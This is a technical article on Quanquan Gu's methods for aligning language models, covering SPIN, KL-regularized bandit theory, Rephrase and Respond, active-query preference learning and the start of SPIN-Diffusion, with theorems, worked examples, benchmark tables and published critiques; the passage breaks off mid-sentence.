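# Quanquan Gu's self-play methods for aligning language models

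## Quanquan Gu's background and the training methods he started from

Quanquan Gu is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) who works on machine learning theory and training large language models. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, he is known mainly as the senior author of two methods from 2024. SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning) trains a language model against its own previous version, using a fixed set of example responses. SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization) trains a model to win comparisons against its own earlier responses. Both are meant to get more improvement out of each piece of human writing or judgment, which costs far more than text a model generates itself.

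Gu is an associate professor of computer science and head of the UCLA Artificial General Intelligence Lab, according to his homepage. He received his doctorate from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2014. His dissertation, which UCLA's engineering school lists as *Online and Active Learning of Big Networks*, was partly about active learning, which studies how an algorithm should choose the examples people label so that they need to label fewer. Academic Tree, a user-edited database, names the data mining researcher Jiawei Han as his adviser and places Gu at the University of Virginia from 2015 to 2018, then at UCLA. Most of his papers from those years are about optimization and statistics, including why gradient descent succeeds in training very wide neural networks. He won a Sloan Research Fellowship in 2022.

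He has also worked in industry. His profile on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, lists ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, among his organizations. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *10年太慢！顾全全团队叫板Dario* (2026) that Gu led the ByteDance team behind SeedFold, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. It also reported that in June 2026 he founded Geodesic Intelligence, a 15-person company that builds similar models for drug discovery. The article is promotional in tone, and Gu's homepage mentions neither company.

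In Gu's papers, "alignment" means how closely a model's responses match a given target, which is a narrower meaning than in much of the debate about AI risk. For SPIN, the target is the distribution of responses in a set of examples, and for SPPO it is a set of preferences between responses. The mathematics does not cover whether those examples or preferences are good. A search for public statements by Gu on AI risk, safety or governance found none.

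### Imitation, comparison and the KL penalty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy and write π(y|x) for the probability it assigns to response y given prompt x. Suppose the prompt asks the model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. Response A is "Sunlight is a mix of colors, and air scatters the blue part most." Response B is "Rayleigh scattering varies with the inverse fourth power of wavelength." Both are true, but few ten-year-olds would understand B.

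Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. A person or a stronger model writes a good response y to each prompt x, and training raises the probability of that response by minimizing −log π(y|x). SFT needs one example response per prompt and no comparisons. The model learns to produce text like the examples, but the data don't mark any responses as mistakes. Good examples also take a long time to write.

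In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mostly judge responses instead of writing them. The model, usually after SFT, generates two or more responses to a prompt, and a person picks the one they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to score responses. The language model then generates responses to more prompts, and reinforcement learning trains it to produce responses that score well.

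To turn choices into scores, RLHF needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score r(x, y) and sets

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning. A lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Under this assumption, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C even more often, because the scores fall from A to B to C. No set of scores can therefore fit a group in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

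The reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that chases it without limit may drift toward odd responses that happen to score well. RLHF therefore subtracts a cost for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the SFT model. The cost is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The quantity to maximize becomes

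J(π) = average reward of π − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Exactly one policy maximizes J, and Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, a paper from Gu's group, state its well-known form:

π_best(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

So the best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. For example, if there are only two possible responses, A and B, the reference model might give them probabilities of 20% and 80%, with rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy then gives A about 40% when β = 1, about 97% when β = 0.2, and about 22% when β = 10, which is close to the reference model's 20%.

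Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs this formula backward. If the reward determines the best policy, then the policy also determines the reward: r(x, y) equals β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model at all:

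loss = −log σ( β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

Here y_w is the response that the judge chose and y_l is the one it rejected. Training raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, compared with the reference model. Because the loss depends only on this relative change, it can fall even when y_w becomes less likely, as long as the probability of y_l falls by a larger factor. DPO needs a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, all of which can come from a dataset collected in advance. This makes it much simpler to run than RLHF, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and needs someone to supply the comparisons.

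### Comparisons without a ranking

Before applying comparisons of this kind to language models, Gu's group had studied them in a simpler setting called a bandit problem. A learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, without knowing how good each one is. Its regret is the total it loses by not choosing the best arm every time. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms per round and sees only which one won.

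Much of the earlier work on dueling bandits assumed that the results reflect a true ranking. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, dropped that assumption because preferences can form cycles, as when basketball team A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Their model keeps a curve like the logistic σ above but applies it to a description of the pair being compared rather than to a difference between two separate scores, so it can represent these cycles.

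Without a ranking, the meaning of "best" is no longer obvious. Wu and colleagues use the Borda score, which is an option's chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The Borda scores are then 65% for A, 50% for C and 35% for B. A scores highest even though it usually loses to C, because it beats B so often.

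They proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than d^(2/3) · T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds and d the number of features that describe a pair. They also gave algorithms that reach this rate up to logarithmic factors. The simplest one starts with exploratory comparisons, then commits to the option that looks best. In ordinary bandits, algorithms can achieve regret of about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 rather than 10,000. Regret is higher here because estimating an option's Borda score requires comparing it with weak rivals as well as strong ones, and the regret counts both options in each pair.

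Yue Wu, the paper's first author, was later first author of SPPO, which also works with the probability of winning rather than a score. Instead of the Borda criterion, SPPO uses something closer to the von Neumann winner, an alternative that the bandit paper mentions in passing. The von Neumann winner is a random mix of options that wins at least half the time against every rival. In the example above, that mix is C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth of the time each, so the two criteria favor different options.

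### How much feedback the KL penalty saves

After SPIN and SPPO, Gu's group studied whether the KL penalty does more than keep the model near its starting point. The penalty also seems to reduce the amount of feedback needed, provided success is measured by the penalized objective J.

Earlier analyses had found that getting within ε of the best value of J takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) reduced this to 1/ε for small ε and extended the analysis to preference data. For ε = 0.01, the factor is 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The result relied on the reference policy covering the relevant responses well. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed the need for strong coverage by having the algorithm explore optimistically, which means rating options more favorably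 when it has seldom tried them. The algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Ji and colleagues then found the rate almost exactly for the simplest case, a bandit with K options. They write η for 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty. When η is below √(T/K), their algorithm's regret is at most about ηK · log²T, and they prove that no algorithm can do better than about ηK · log T. When η is above √(T/K), the penalty hardly matters and the regret returns to the usual √(KT).

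A strong penalty helps because it makes the best policy change smoothly as the rewards change, so a small error in an estimated reward reduces performance only in proportion to the error's square. After n tries of an option, the error is about 1/√n and its square about 1/n. Over T rounds, the squared errors add up to roughly log T, compared with roughly √T for the errors themselves. In simulations with four options and a million rounds, the worst-case regret grew like √T without a penalty. With a penalty, the growth slowed over time, most clearly where the penalty was strongest.

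Two things limit what this result means for language models. The faster rate is partly due to measuring regret on J, a less demanding goal than plain reward, and Ji and colleagues note that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on J may not be optimal on plain reward. The bound also grows in proportion to K, the number of options, which for a language model are all the responses it could write. That number is far too large for the bound to give a useful figure.

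### Self-training from a weak start

Gu's earlier theory work includes a precursor to SPIN. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) studies whether a classifier can improve by training on its own guesses. The data form two round clouds of points, one for each class, and the classifier is a flat boundary between them. The algorithm uses the current classifier to label a batch of unlabeled points, takes one gradient step that makes the classifier more confident in those labels, rescales the weights to length one, and repeats with a new batch.

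This works despite the risk of circularity because greater confidence means pushing the boundary away from the points. The points are sparsest in the gap between the clouds, where the best boundary lies. The rescaling also matters because the classifier could otherwise become more confident by increasing its weights without moving the boundary.

The main theorem applies to a starting classifier whose error is below a fixed constant. Self-training on about d/ε² unlabeled points, where d is the number of dimensions, then brings the error to within ε of the lowest any classifier could achieve. If the clouds are far enough apart, a number of labeled points proportional to d is enough to produce the starting classifier. That number does not depend on ε, so higher accuracy requires more unlabeled data but no more human labels.

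The theorem requires the "weak" starting classifier to be right more than 99.5% of the time. It limits the classifier's error rate to R²/(72·C·U′), where C is at least 1 and the data have a density of at least 1/U′ inside a disc of radius R. Since total probability cannot exceed 1, R²/U′ is at most 1/π, and the limit is at most about 0.44%. This probably reflects slack in the proof more than a real threshold, but the guarantee as proved only covers improving a classifier that is already good.

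Zixiang Chen, one of the paper's three lead authors, was later first author of SPIN, whose full title, *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, echoes the earlier one. Like the 2021 algorithm, SPIN starts with a fixed amount of human data and then improves the model using its own output. But the 2021 algorithm treats the model's guesses as correct, whereas SPIN trains the model to move away from its own responses.

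## January 2024: SPIN trains a model against its previous version

SPIN further improves a model that has already gone through SFT, using the same kind of example responses. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) noticed that such a model's answers were still worse than the examples. One prompt in their dataset is about how most commuters travel in Southampton. The dataset's answer is that current data are unavailable but that buses have historically been the most popular choice. The model answered that 55% drive, 23% use public transportation, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures it had probably made up. SPIN uses the model's answer as an example of what to avoid, which SFT cannot do.

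### One iteration

In each iteration, the current model, π_t, writes one response y′ to every prompt x in the dataset. Training then adjusts a copy of the model so that the dataset's response y becomes more likely relative to y′ than it was under π_t. The adjusted copy, π_(t+1), writes the responses for the next iteration. On the Southampton prompt, the model's next answer described the town's buses, trains and ferries without giving any percentages.

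Chen and colleagues derive the training loss from a game with two players. The first is a function f that scores responses. Training chooses f so that the dataset's responses score higher than those of π_t, by minimizing the average of

ℓ( f(x, y) − f(x, y′) ), where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)).

This logistic loss flattens out once the gap in scores is large. With a linear loss, training could keep lowering the loss forever by pushing the score of y′ toward minus infinity.

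The second player is the next model. It maximizes the penalized objective J from RLHF, with f as the reward, π_t as the reference model and λ as the strength of the penalty, so the best policy has the same form as before:

π_(t+1)(y|x) is proportional to π_t(y|x) · exp(f(x, y) / λ).

Running the formula backward, as in DPO, turns f into λ · log(π_(t+1)(y|x) / π_t(y|x)), up to a term that cancels. If training considers only scoring functions of this form, one set of weights can play both parts, and finding the best f also produces the next model. The loss for one pair of responses becomes

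loss = −log σ( λ · log(π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) − λ · log(π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x)) ).

This is the DPO loss with the dataset's response as the winner, the model's response as the loser and the previous model as the reference. The main difference is that SPIN always treats the dataset's response as better, so it doesn't need a judge to compare the two. But the label is wrong whenever the model has written the better answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that a dataset's response may be no better than the model's, or partly worse.

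SPIN also differs from DPO in its goal, which is to match p_data, the target distribution of example responses. It does not assume a Bradley-Terry model of preferences, and its theory allows convex, decreasing losses other than the logistic one.

### What the theorems prove

Theorem 5.2 in the SPIN paper assumes that the model can represent p_data exactly and that ℓ is convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero. Under the first part of the theorem, if π_t already equals p_data, then π_t minimizes the loss for the next iteration for any λ. In that case y and y′ come from the same distribution, so each pair is equally likely to occur in either order. Because ℓ is convex, favoring one response over the other cannot lower the average loss.

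The second part is that if π_t differs from p_data, then for some λ, π_t does not minimize the loss. The proof shows that p_data has a lower loss than π_t when λ is small enough.

Theorem 5.4 describes the size of the step. It assumes the logistic loss, a model able to represent the result, and training that finds the global minimum. Under those conditions,

π_(t+1)(y|x) is proportional to π_t(y|x) · (p_data(y|x) / π_t(y|x))^(1/λ).

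Training raises the probability of responses that are too rare compared with p_data and lowers the probability of those that are too common. The two theorems show that p_data is the stopping point. Whether repeated training reaches that point depends on λ, and the theorems do not prove that it does.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, with p_data = (0.8, 0.2), and that the model starts at (0.5, 0.5). The target odds of A against B are 4 to 1 and the starting odds are 1 to 1. Each exact update multiplies the remaining gap, measured in the logarithm of the odds, by 1 − 1/λ. The probability of A then changes as follows:

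| λ | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.999999 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

With λ = 1, the model reaches the target in one step, and with larger values it approaches gradually. With λ between 1/2 and 1, it overshoots but eventually settles. Below 1/2, it overshoots by more each time and never settles.

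Li and colleagues later proved convergence for λ of at least 1. Each exact update then multiplies the KL divergence between p_data and the model by at most 1 − 1/λ, so it shrinks toward zero. But the SPIN experiments used a λ of 0.1 for most of the training and 5.0 for the last iteration, according to the paper's appendix, which calls the parameter β. Exact updates at 0.1 would have swung from one extreme to the other, as in the bottom row of the table. The real training did not, presumably because it stopped far short of the global minimum. Each iteration made only two passes over the data, at a very low learning rate. Theorem 5.4 therefore describes the iterations at 0.1 poorly.

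The theorems also don't explain why SPIN should work better than SFT. The SFT loss is also lowest when π equals p_data, so with unlimited data and perfect training, both methods would produce the same model. Any advantage for SPIN must come from how it performs with limited data and imperfect training. One plausible reason is that the rejected responses expose the model's current mistakes, but the evidence for an advantage is experimental.

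### The experiment

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had made by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the UltraChat200k dataset. They sampled 50,000 prompts from the same dataset and ran four iterations, numbered 0 to 3. From iteration 1 onward, they also reused the previous iteration's responses, which doubled the training set to 100,000 pairs. Generation and training together took about 36 hours on eight A100 chips.

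Their main measure was the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks that Hugging Face used at the time to rank open models. The table shows this average and the scores on three of the benchmarks: TruthfulQA (whether a model repeats common falsehoods), GSM8K (grade-school math problems), and MMLU (knowledge of many subjects).

| Model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of six |
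|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.73 | 26.76 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| One more pass of SFT | 44.39 | 25.85 | 57.89 | 57.23 |
| DPO on about 62,000 pairs | 55.19 | 33.43 | 58.52 | 61.31 |
| SPIN, iteration 0 | 49.18 | 35.10 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, iteration 1 | 55.17 | 35.78 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, iteration 2 | 54.91 | 38.06 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, iteration 3 | 54.90 | 38.97 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
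| SPIN, then DPO | 60.07 | 37.98 | 59.68 | 64.05 |

The average rose by about five points, and TruthfulQA and GSM8K account for more than three-quarters of the total gain. Scores on MMLU and Winogrande, a commonsense benchmark, fell slightly. On MT-Bench, where a stronger language model grades open-ended answers out of 10, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 by iteration 2.

The DPO model in the table had the same starting point as SPIN but learned from comparisons judged by GPT-4. It scored slightly higher than SPIN did after one iteration, but lower than SPIN did after two. So SPIN matched the benefit of a large set of preference labels without using any, although it needed more rounds of generation and training. Running DPO after SPIN added another 0.89 points, mostly through TruthfulQA and Winogrande, so the preference data still contained information that the example responses did not.

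Two further tests suggest that the gain came from the model's own responses. An extra pass of SFT on the original data lowered the starting model's average by almost a point, and in a separate run from Mistral-7B, the second and third passes added less than one point. SPIN, by contrast, improved as the number of prompts grew from 14,000 to 26,000 to 50,000. Generating new responses also helped. Training longer on the responses from iteration 0 brought little improvement after the second pass and never reached the level of iteration 1.

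The gains shrank with each iteration, from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the model reaching its limit, but their settings probably contributed. They cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two iterations and raised λ fiftyfold for the last one, and both adjustments reduce how much the model changes.

### Where the example responses came from

The SPIN paper's central claim is that a model can improve without "additional human-annotated data". This is true in the narrow sense that SPIN needed no new examples or labels beyond an existing SFT dataset. But the paper also wrongly describes the responses in that dataset, UltraChat200k, as human. UltraChat200k is a subset of UltraChat, a collection of about 1.4 million dialogues that its makers generated with OpenAI's models.

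The experiment therefore tested whether a small model could learn more from the output of a stronger one, which is usually called distillation. The paper says that SPIN does not need an expert annotator such as a person or a more advanced model like GPT-4. SPIN needed no annotator to compare responses, but a more advanced model had written every winning response. The method would run the same way on text by human experts. The gains might differ, because human answers vary more in style and quality than the output of one family of models, but the experiment did not test this.

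### The instability critique and the triplet method

A group at Nanjing University and Alibaba argues in two papers that SPIN becomes unstable as the model improves. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that when the model's response is identical to the dataset's, the two halves of the loss cancel. The loss is then log 2 for every possible model, so the pair gives training no direction. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *SPACE*.

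This is correct for identical responses but not for identical distributions. If y and y′ are different texts from the same distribution, the logistic loss still penalizes any change in their relative probability on average, as in the first part of Theorem 5.2. Long answers rarely match word for word, so the argument applies mainly to short outputs. It could matter in *FormulaSPIN* (2026), which uses SPIN to train models to write spreadsheet formulas. Exact matches made up 71.4% of the self-generated formulas at first and 76.1% later. For long answers, noise seems a more likely source of trouble. Once the model is close to the target, which of the two responses is better is nearly random, and with few pairs per prompt, training may fit that noise.

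The triplet paper's other objection is that the SPIN loss rewards a change in probability relative to the previous model, whereas the model generates text according to the probability itself. As with DPO, the loss can therefore fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. In a rerun of SPIN, nearly half of the samples at iteration 1 had a higher reward but a lower probability. The SPACE experiments showed a related effect. The rewards of the dataset's responses fell during training, and the loss improved only because the rewards of the model's responses fell faster.

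The triplet method, T-SPIN, changes both parts of the loss. It adds a third response, y₀, which the original model wrote before any self-play, and it drops the reference model:

loss = ℓ( α · log(π(y|x) / π(y′|x)) ) + β · ℓ( α · log(π(y′|x) / π(y₀|x)) ).

α sets the scale, and β is the weight on the new term, usually 0.1. Even if y and y′ become identical, the second term still provides a training signal, because it favors the recent response over the original one. T-SPIN needs no more human data than SPIN, and it generates y₀ only once.

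Wang and colleagues compared the methods on ten benchmarks, using 50,000 UltraChat examples and the same Zephyr starting model. SPIN raised the average score from 38.56 to a peak of 41.14 at iteration 2, but the score fell to 40.62 by iteration 4. T-SPIN's average rose throughout and ended at 43.47, compared with 42.01 for SFT on the full 200,000 examples. Without the y₀ term, T-SPIN scored 41.79, so both changes seem to help. Most of T-SPIN's gain came from GSM8K and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The starting model scored under 3% on IFEval.

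### Other reruns of SPIN

These experiments also partly replicate SPIN. Its gain in math largely held up, with GSM8K rising from 25.85 to 36.62 at iteration 2, close to the original result. The broader improvement did not hold up, because by iteration 4 SPIN scored well above the starting model on GSM8K and IFEval but averaged more than a point lower on the other eight benchmarks.

SPIN changed average benchmark scores little when it started from Mistral-7B without prior SFT. In the triplet paper, the average went from 42.51 to 42.32 over five iterations. In the SPACE paper, which used a different mix of benchmarks, it rose from 48.42 to a peak of 49.33, then fell to 48.57. The two papers have most of their authors in common and used the same model and number of examples, yet their GSM8K scores for SPIN at iteration 1 were 39.67 and 32.85. With that much variation between runs, a one-point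 change between iterations is weak evidence about stability.

Li and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' SPIN code on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and a version of Mistral-7B, with five random seeds each. They trained each starting model with either SFT or SPIN, whereas Chen and colleagues had used SPIN after SFT. Across four general benchmarks, three iterations of SPIN scored within about 0.2 points of SFT on every model. On GSM8K, which they ran only for the two smaller models, SPIN scored higher than SFT by 0.6 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.2 on Mistral-7B.

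An earlier paper, *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024), found that later iterations of SPIN were better than the first at reasoning and role-play. The paper's own version of SPIN, with extra KL regularization, appeared to do better in science and the humanities.

All of these papers used SPIN as a baseline for a competing method, so the researchers had more reason to tune their own method than SPIN. Together, the results support the claim that SPIN improves weaker models at math, but not that it is generally better than SFT.

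### The ceiling

SPIN's theory implies that a fixed target distribution limits the model's performance, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Once the model's responses are indistinguishable from the examples, SPIN can't improve it further. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) similarly describes SPIN as a way to recover a "demonstration-level policy". If a model already writes better answers than those in the dataset, SPIN would train it toward worse ones.

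The level of the ceiling depends on the dataset, but in later experiments progress also stopped after a few iterations. *FormulaSPIN* plateaued after three or four. On spreadsheets unlike its training data, the share of formulas that exactly matched the correct one rose from 63.4% to 69.1% and then stayed there. Li and colleagues ran their own variant of SPIN for six iterations on Qwen3-4B and saw little improvement after the third.

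Self-play without a fixed set of example responses needs some other source of correction. SPPO and related methods up to 2025 use a judge to compare the model's responses, so the model isn't limited by any particular dataset. Li and colleagues argue that the judge then becomes the limit, because the model learns to imitate the judge's preferences.

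## 2023 and 2024: less human input in prompts, preference labels and image training

Around the time of SPIN's release, Gu's group also tried to reduce the human effort needed to word questions, label pairs of responses, and compare images.

### Rephrase and Respond

A question that seems clear to the person asking it can still mislead a language model. *Rephrase and Respond* (RaR; Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has the model restate each question before answering it. The method changes only the prompt and requires no training.

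One example is "Was Mother Teresa born on an even month?" She was born in August, the eighth month, so the answer is yes. GPT-4 sometimes called August an odd month. Its explanations suggest that it sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days, and August has 31. When GPT-4 restated the same question about Abraham Lincoln, it specified that January counts as 1 and December as 12, which removes the ambiguity.

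In the one-step version, the prompt contains the question and the instruction "Rephrase and expand the question, and respond." In the two-step version, one model rewrites the question, and a second prompt gives both wordings to the model that answers. The two models can differ, so a stronger model can clarify questions for a weaker one.

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in October 2023, in percent, with the one-step version. Each task had between 104 and 369 questions.

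| Task | Original question | RaR |
|---|---|---|
| Born on an even day? | 54.3 | 93.3 |
| Born in an even month? | 58.1 | 84.0 |
| Born in an even year? | 57.1 | 89.5 |
| Which person was born earlier? | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Commonsense questions | 84.1 | 85.5 |
| Working out dates | 69.9 | 75.9 |
| Is this sports sentence plausible? | 79.6 | 84.5 |
| Joining the last letters of two names | 52.1 | 99.1 |
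| Joining the last letters of four names | 21.4 | 86.8 |
| Is the coin still heads up? | 74.6 | 99.1 |
| Average | 65.0 | 89.8 |

Four other wordings of the instruction gave averages of 87% to 89%, so the exact phrase matters little.

Clearer questions probably explain only part of these gains. The coin questions already stated that "flip means reverse", so there was little to clarify. In the paper's examples, GPT-4 answered the original coin questions in one word, but restating them led it to write out each flip. This resembles chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step before answering. In one two-step example, GPT-4 received a clear question about whether Barack Obama was born on an even-numbered day of the month, but it answered no and then gave the date as August 4. RaR beat the instruction "Let's think step by step" on Chinese idioms and a test of stereotypes,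 but the table doesn't include those tasks.

GPT-4 benefited more from rephrasing questions than GPT-3.5 or the smaller Vicuna-13b, both of which did slightly worse on the sports task. GPT-3.5 sometimes made a question worse, for example by turning "even month" into "a month with an even number of days". Vicuna scored 3.6 to 5.0 points higher on five tasks when GPT-4 rephrased the questions than when Vicuna did so itself.

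*Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka, 2025) later tested rephrasing on newer models and a different task, ranking ten items, such as films or recipes, for a user with a known history. Of the 20 prompts compared with a simple baseline, the RaR rephrasing prompt improved rankings the most on average across five inexpensive models. It raised ranking scores by 4.5% on GPT-4.1 mini and 5.9% on Llama 3.3 70B. The more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well with the simple prompt, and added instructions conflicted with the built-in reasoning of o3-mini.

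Two papers from 2026 are less favorable to RaR. *Same Task, Different Statement* tested eight models and found that choosing among prepared rewrites of a problem helped much more than free rewording, which is closer to RaR. Weaker models also gained more than stronger ones, the reverse of what Deng and colleagues found. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* casts doubt on the two-step version. When Claude Haiku answered questions rephrased by itself or by the stronger Sonnet or Opus, its average accuracy varied by no more than 0.4 points depending on which model did the rephrasing. Wording still affects recent models, but these results give no reason to expect gains as large as those of 2023.

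### Active queries

RaR saves people the work of refining questions. Labeling preferences usually takes much more work, because someone has to choose the better response in every pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) reduces the number of labels needed through active learning, one of the subjects of Gu's dissertation. Its algorithms request a label only when it is uncertain which response is better.

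The theoretical version, APPO (Active Proximal Policy Optimization), describes each response by a list of d numbers, φ. It assumes that a response's reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with unknown weights, and that rewards determine wins much as in the Bradley-Terry model. Each label therefore gives information about the weights on whatever distinguishes the two responses. APPO measures its uncertainty about a new pair as

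u = √( (φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ₁ − φ₂) ),

where Σ is a matrix that grows with each labeled pair. If u is above a threshold Γ, APPO requests a label and updates the policy. Otherwise it uses the pair without a label and leaves the policy unchanged.

Suppose each response is described by one number (d = 1), Σ starts at 1, and the two responses in every pair differ by 1. After n labels, u is 1/√(1 + n). If Γ = 0.1, u reaches Γ after 99 labels, and APPO collects no more, however many rounds follow. With d numbers per response, it needs at most about d/Γ² labels.

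The threshold has to be low enough that the remaining uncertainty cannot lead APPO to pick a worse response. This depends on Δ, the smallest gap in reward between a best response and any worse one, across all prompts. A threshold of about Δ/√d is enough, which turns d/Γ² into d²/Δ². Theorem 5.1 states that, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors,

labels ≤ d²/Δ² and regret ≤ d²/Δ.

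APPO's bounds on regret and on the number of labels don't grow with the number of rounds T. An algorithm that requests a label every round uses T labels and has a regret bound of about d√T. APPO's bounds also don't grow with the number of possible responses, an advantage over earlier work on the same problem.

For language models, Δ may be close to zero because many responses to a prompt are almost equally good. Halving Δ quadruples the bound on the number of labels. Setting APPO's threshold requires knowing Δ in advance, and Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values.

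### What the practical version saved

The practical version, ADPO (Active Direct Preference Optimization), replaces u with the gap between the two responses' DPO rewards, which are computed from the language model's own probabilities. In the main experiment, ADPO requested a label when the gap was below 1.5, meaning the model gave neither response more than about an 82% chance of winning. (Equation 6.2 in the paper reverses this condition, but the text and the label counts match the rule given here.) For the remaining pairs, ADPO trains on the model's own choice, called a pseudo-label. As in the group's 2021 self-training work, training on these labels can reinforce the model's confident mistakes.

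APPO's uncertainty measure, u, falls as labels on similar pairs accumulate, but the gap that ADPO uses can stay small forever if two responses are equally good. ADPO may therefore keep requesting labels that add little information. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 5.1 does not cover ADPO.

The researchers tested ADPO on an existing dataset of about 62,000 labeled pairs and counted how many labels it looked up, so they didn't buy any. Simulated feedback is common in this field, partly because real feedback is difficult to collect, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The ADPO paper calls the labels human, but GPT-4 had judged the pairs in the dataset, which the paper identifies as the one used to train zephyr-7b-beta, the DPO model in the SPIN comparison.

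The starting model was again zephyr-7b-sft-full, and the main measure was again the Open LLM Leaderboard average.

| Method | Labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 40.36 | 27.90 | 60.10 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 41.41 | 30.17 | 60.23 | 58.60 |
| DPO, full dataset | 62,000 | 41.88 | 29.72 | 60.22 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 45.52 | 28.51 | 58.89 | 59.01 |
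| ADPO, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 48.41 | 20.39 | 58.89 | 58.12 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 43,000 | 41.79 | 28.81 | 59.99 | 58.50 |

ADPO used 52% of the labels and scored 0.35 points higher than DPO. The whole advantage came from TruthfulQA, and ADPO averaged 0.3 points lower on the other five benchmarks.

Choosing which pairs to label also contributes little to the saving. Ordinary DPO lost only 0.06 points when it stopped after 35,700 labels, so most of the later labels were unnecessary. Without pseudo-labels, active selection scored slightly below DPO at every threshold tested. ADPO's advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own confident guesses. This can hurt performance when labels are scarce. With 16,000 labels, the GSM8K score fell well below that of the starting model.

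The DPO baseline was also weak. It gained 1.4 points over the starting model, while zephyr-7b-beta gained 3.2 in the SPIN paper, so the experiment doesn't show that ADPO would match a better DPO run.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later tested a different selection rule, without pseudo-labels, and got a similar result. The rule chose prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then response pairs with the largest reward gaps, whereas ADPO favors small gaps. On four models with up to about 7 billion parameters, active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability under random selection.

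### Comparing images one denoising step at a time

SPIN-Diffusion applies self-play to image generation. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns data into noise (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). To make a picture, it starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the text prompt.

SPIN requires the probability of each response, which a language model can calculate by multiplying the probabilities of successive pieces of text. A diffusion model can produce the same picture through many different sequences of noisy images, so the picture's probability is an integral over all of them, which is impractical to compute.

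Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, avoided the integral by comparing sequences instead of finished pictures. The probability of a single step is easy to calculate because it depends only on the squared distance between the model's prediction and the actual next image. If E is this squared error for a training image and E′ is the error for an image the previous model generated, the loss at one step is

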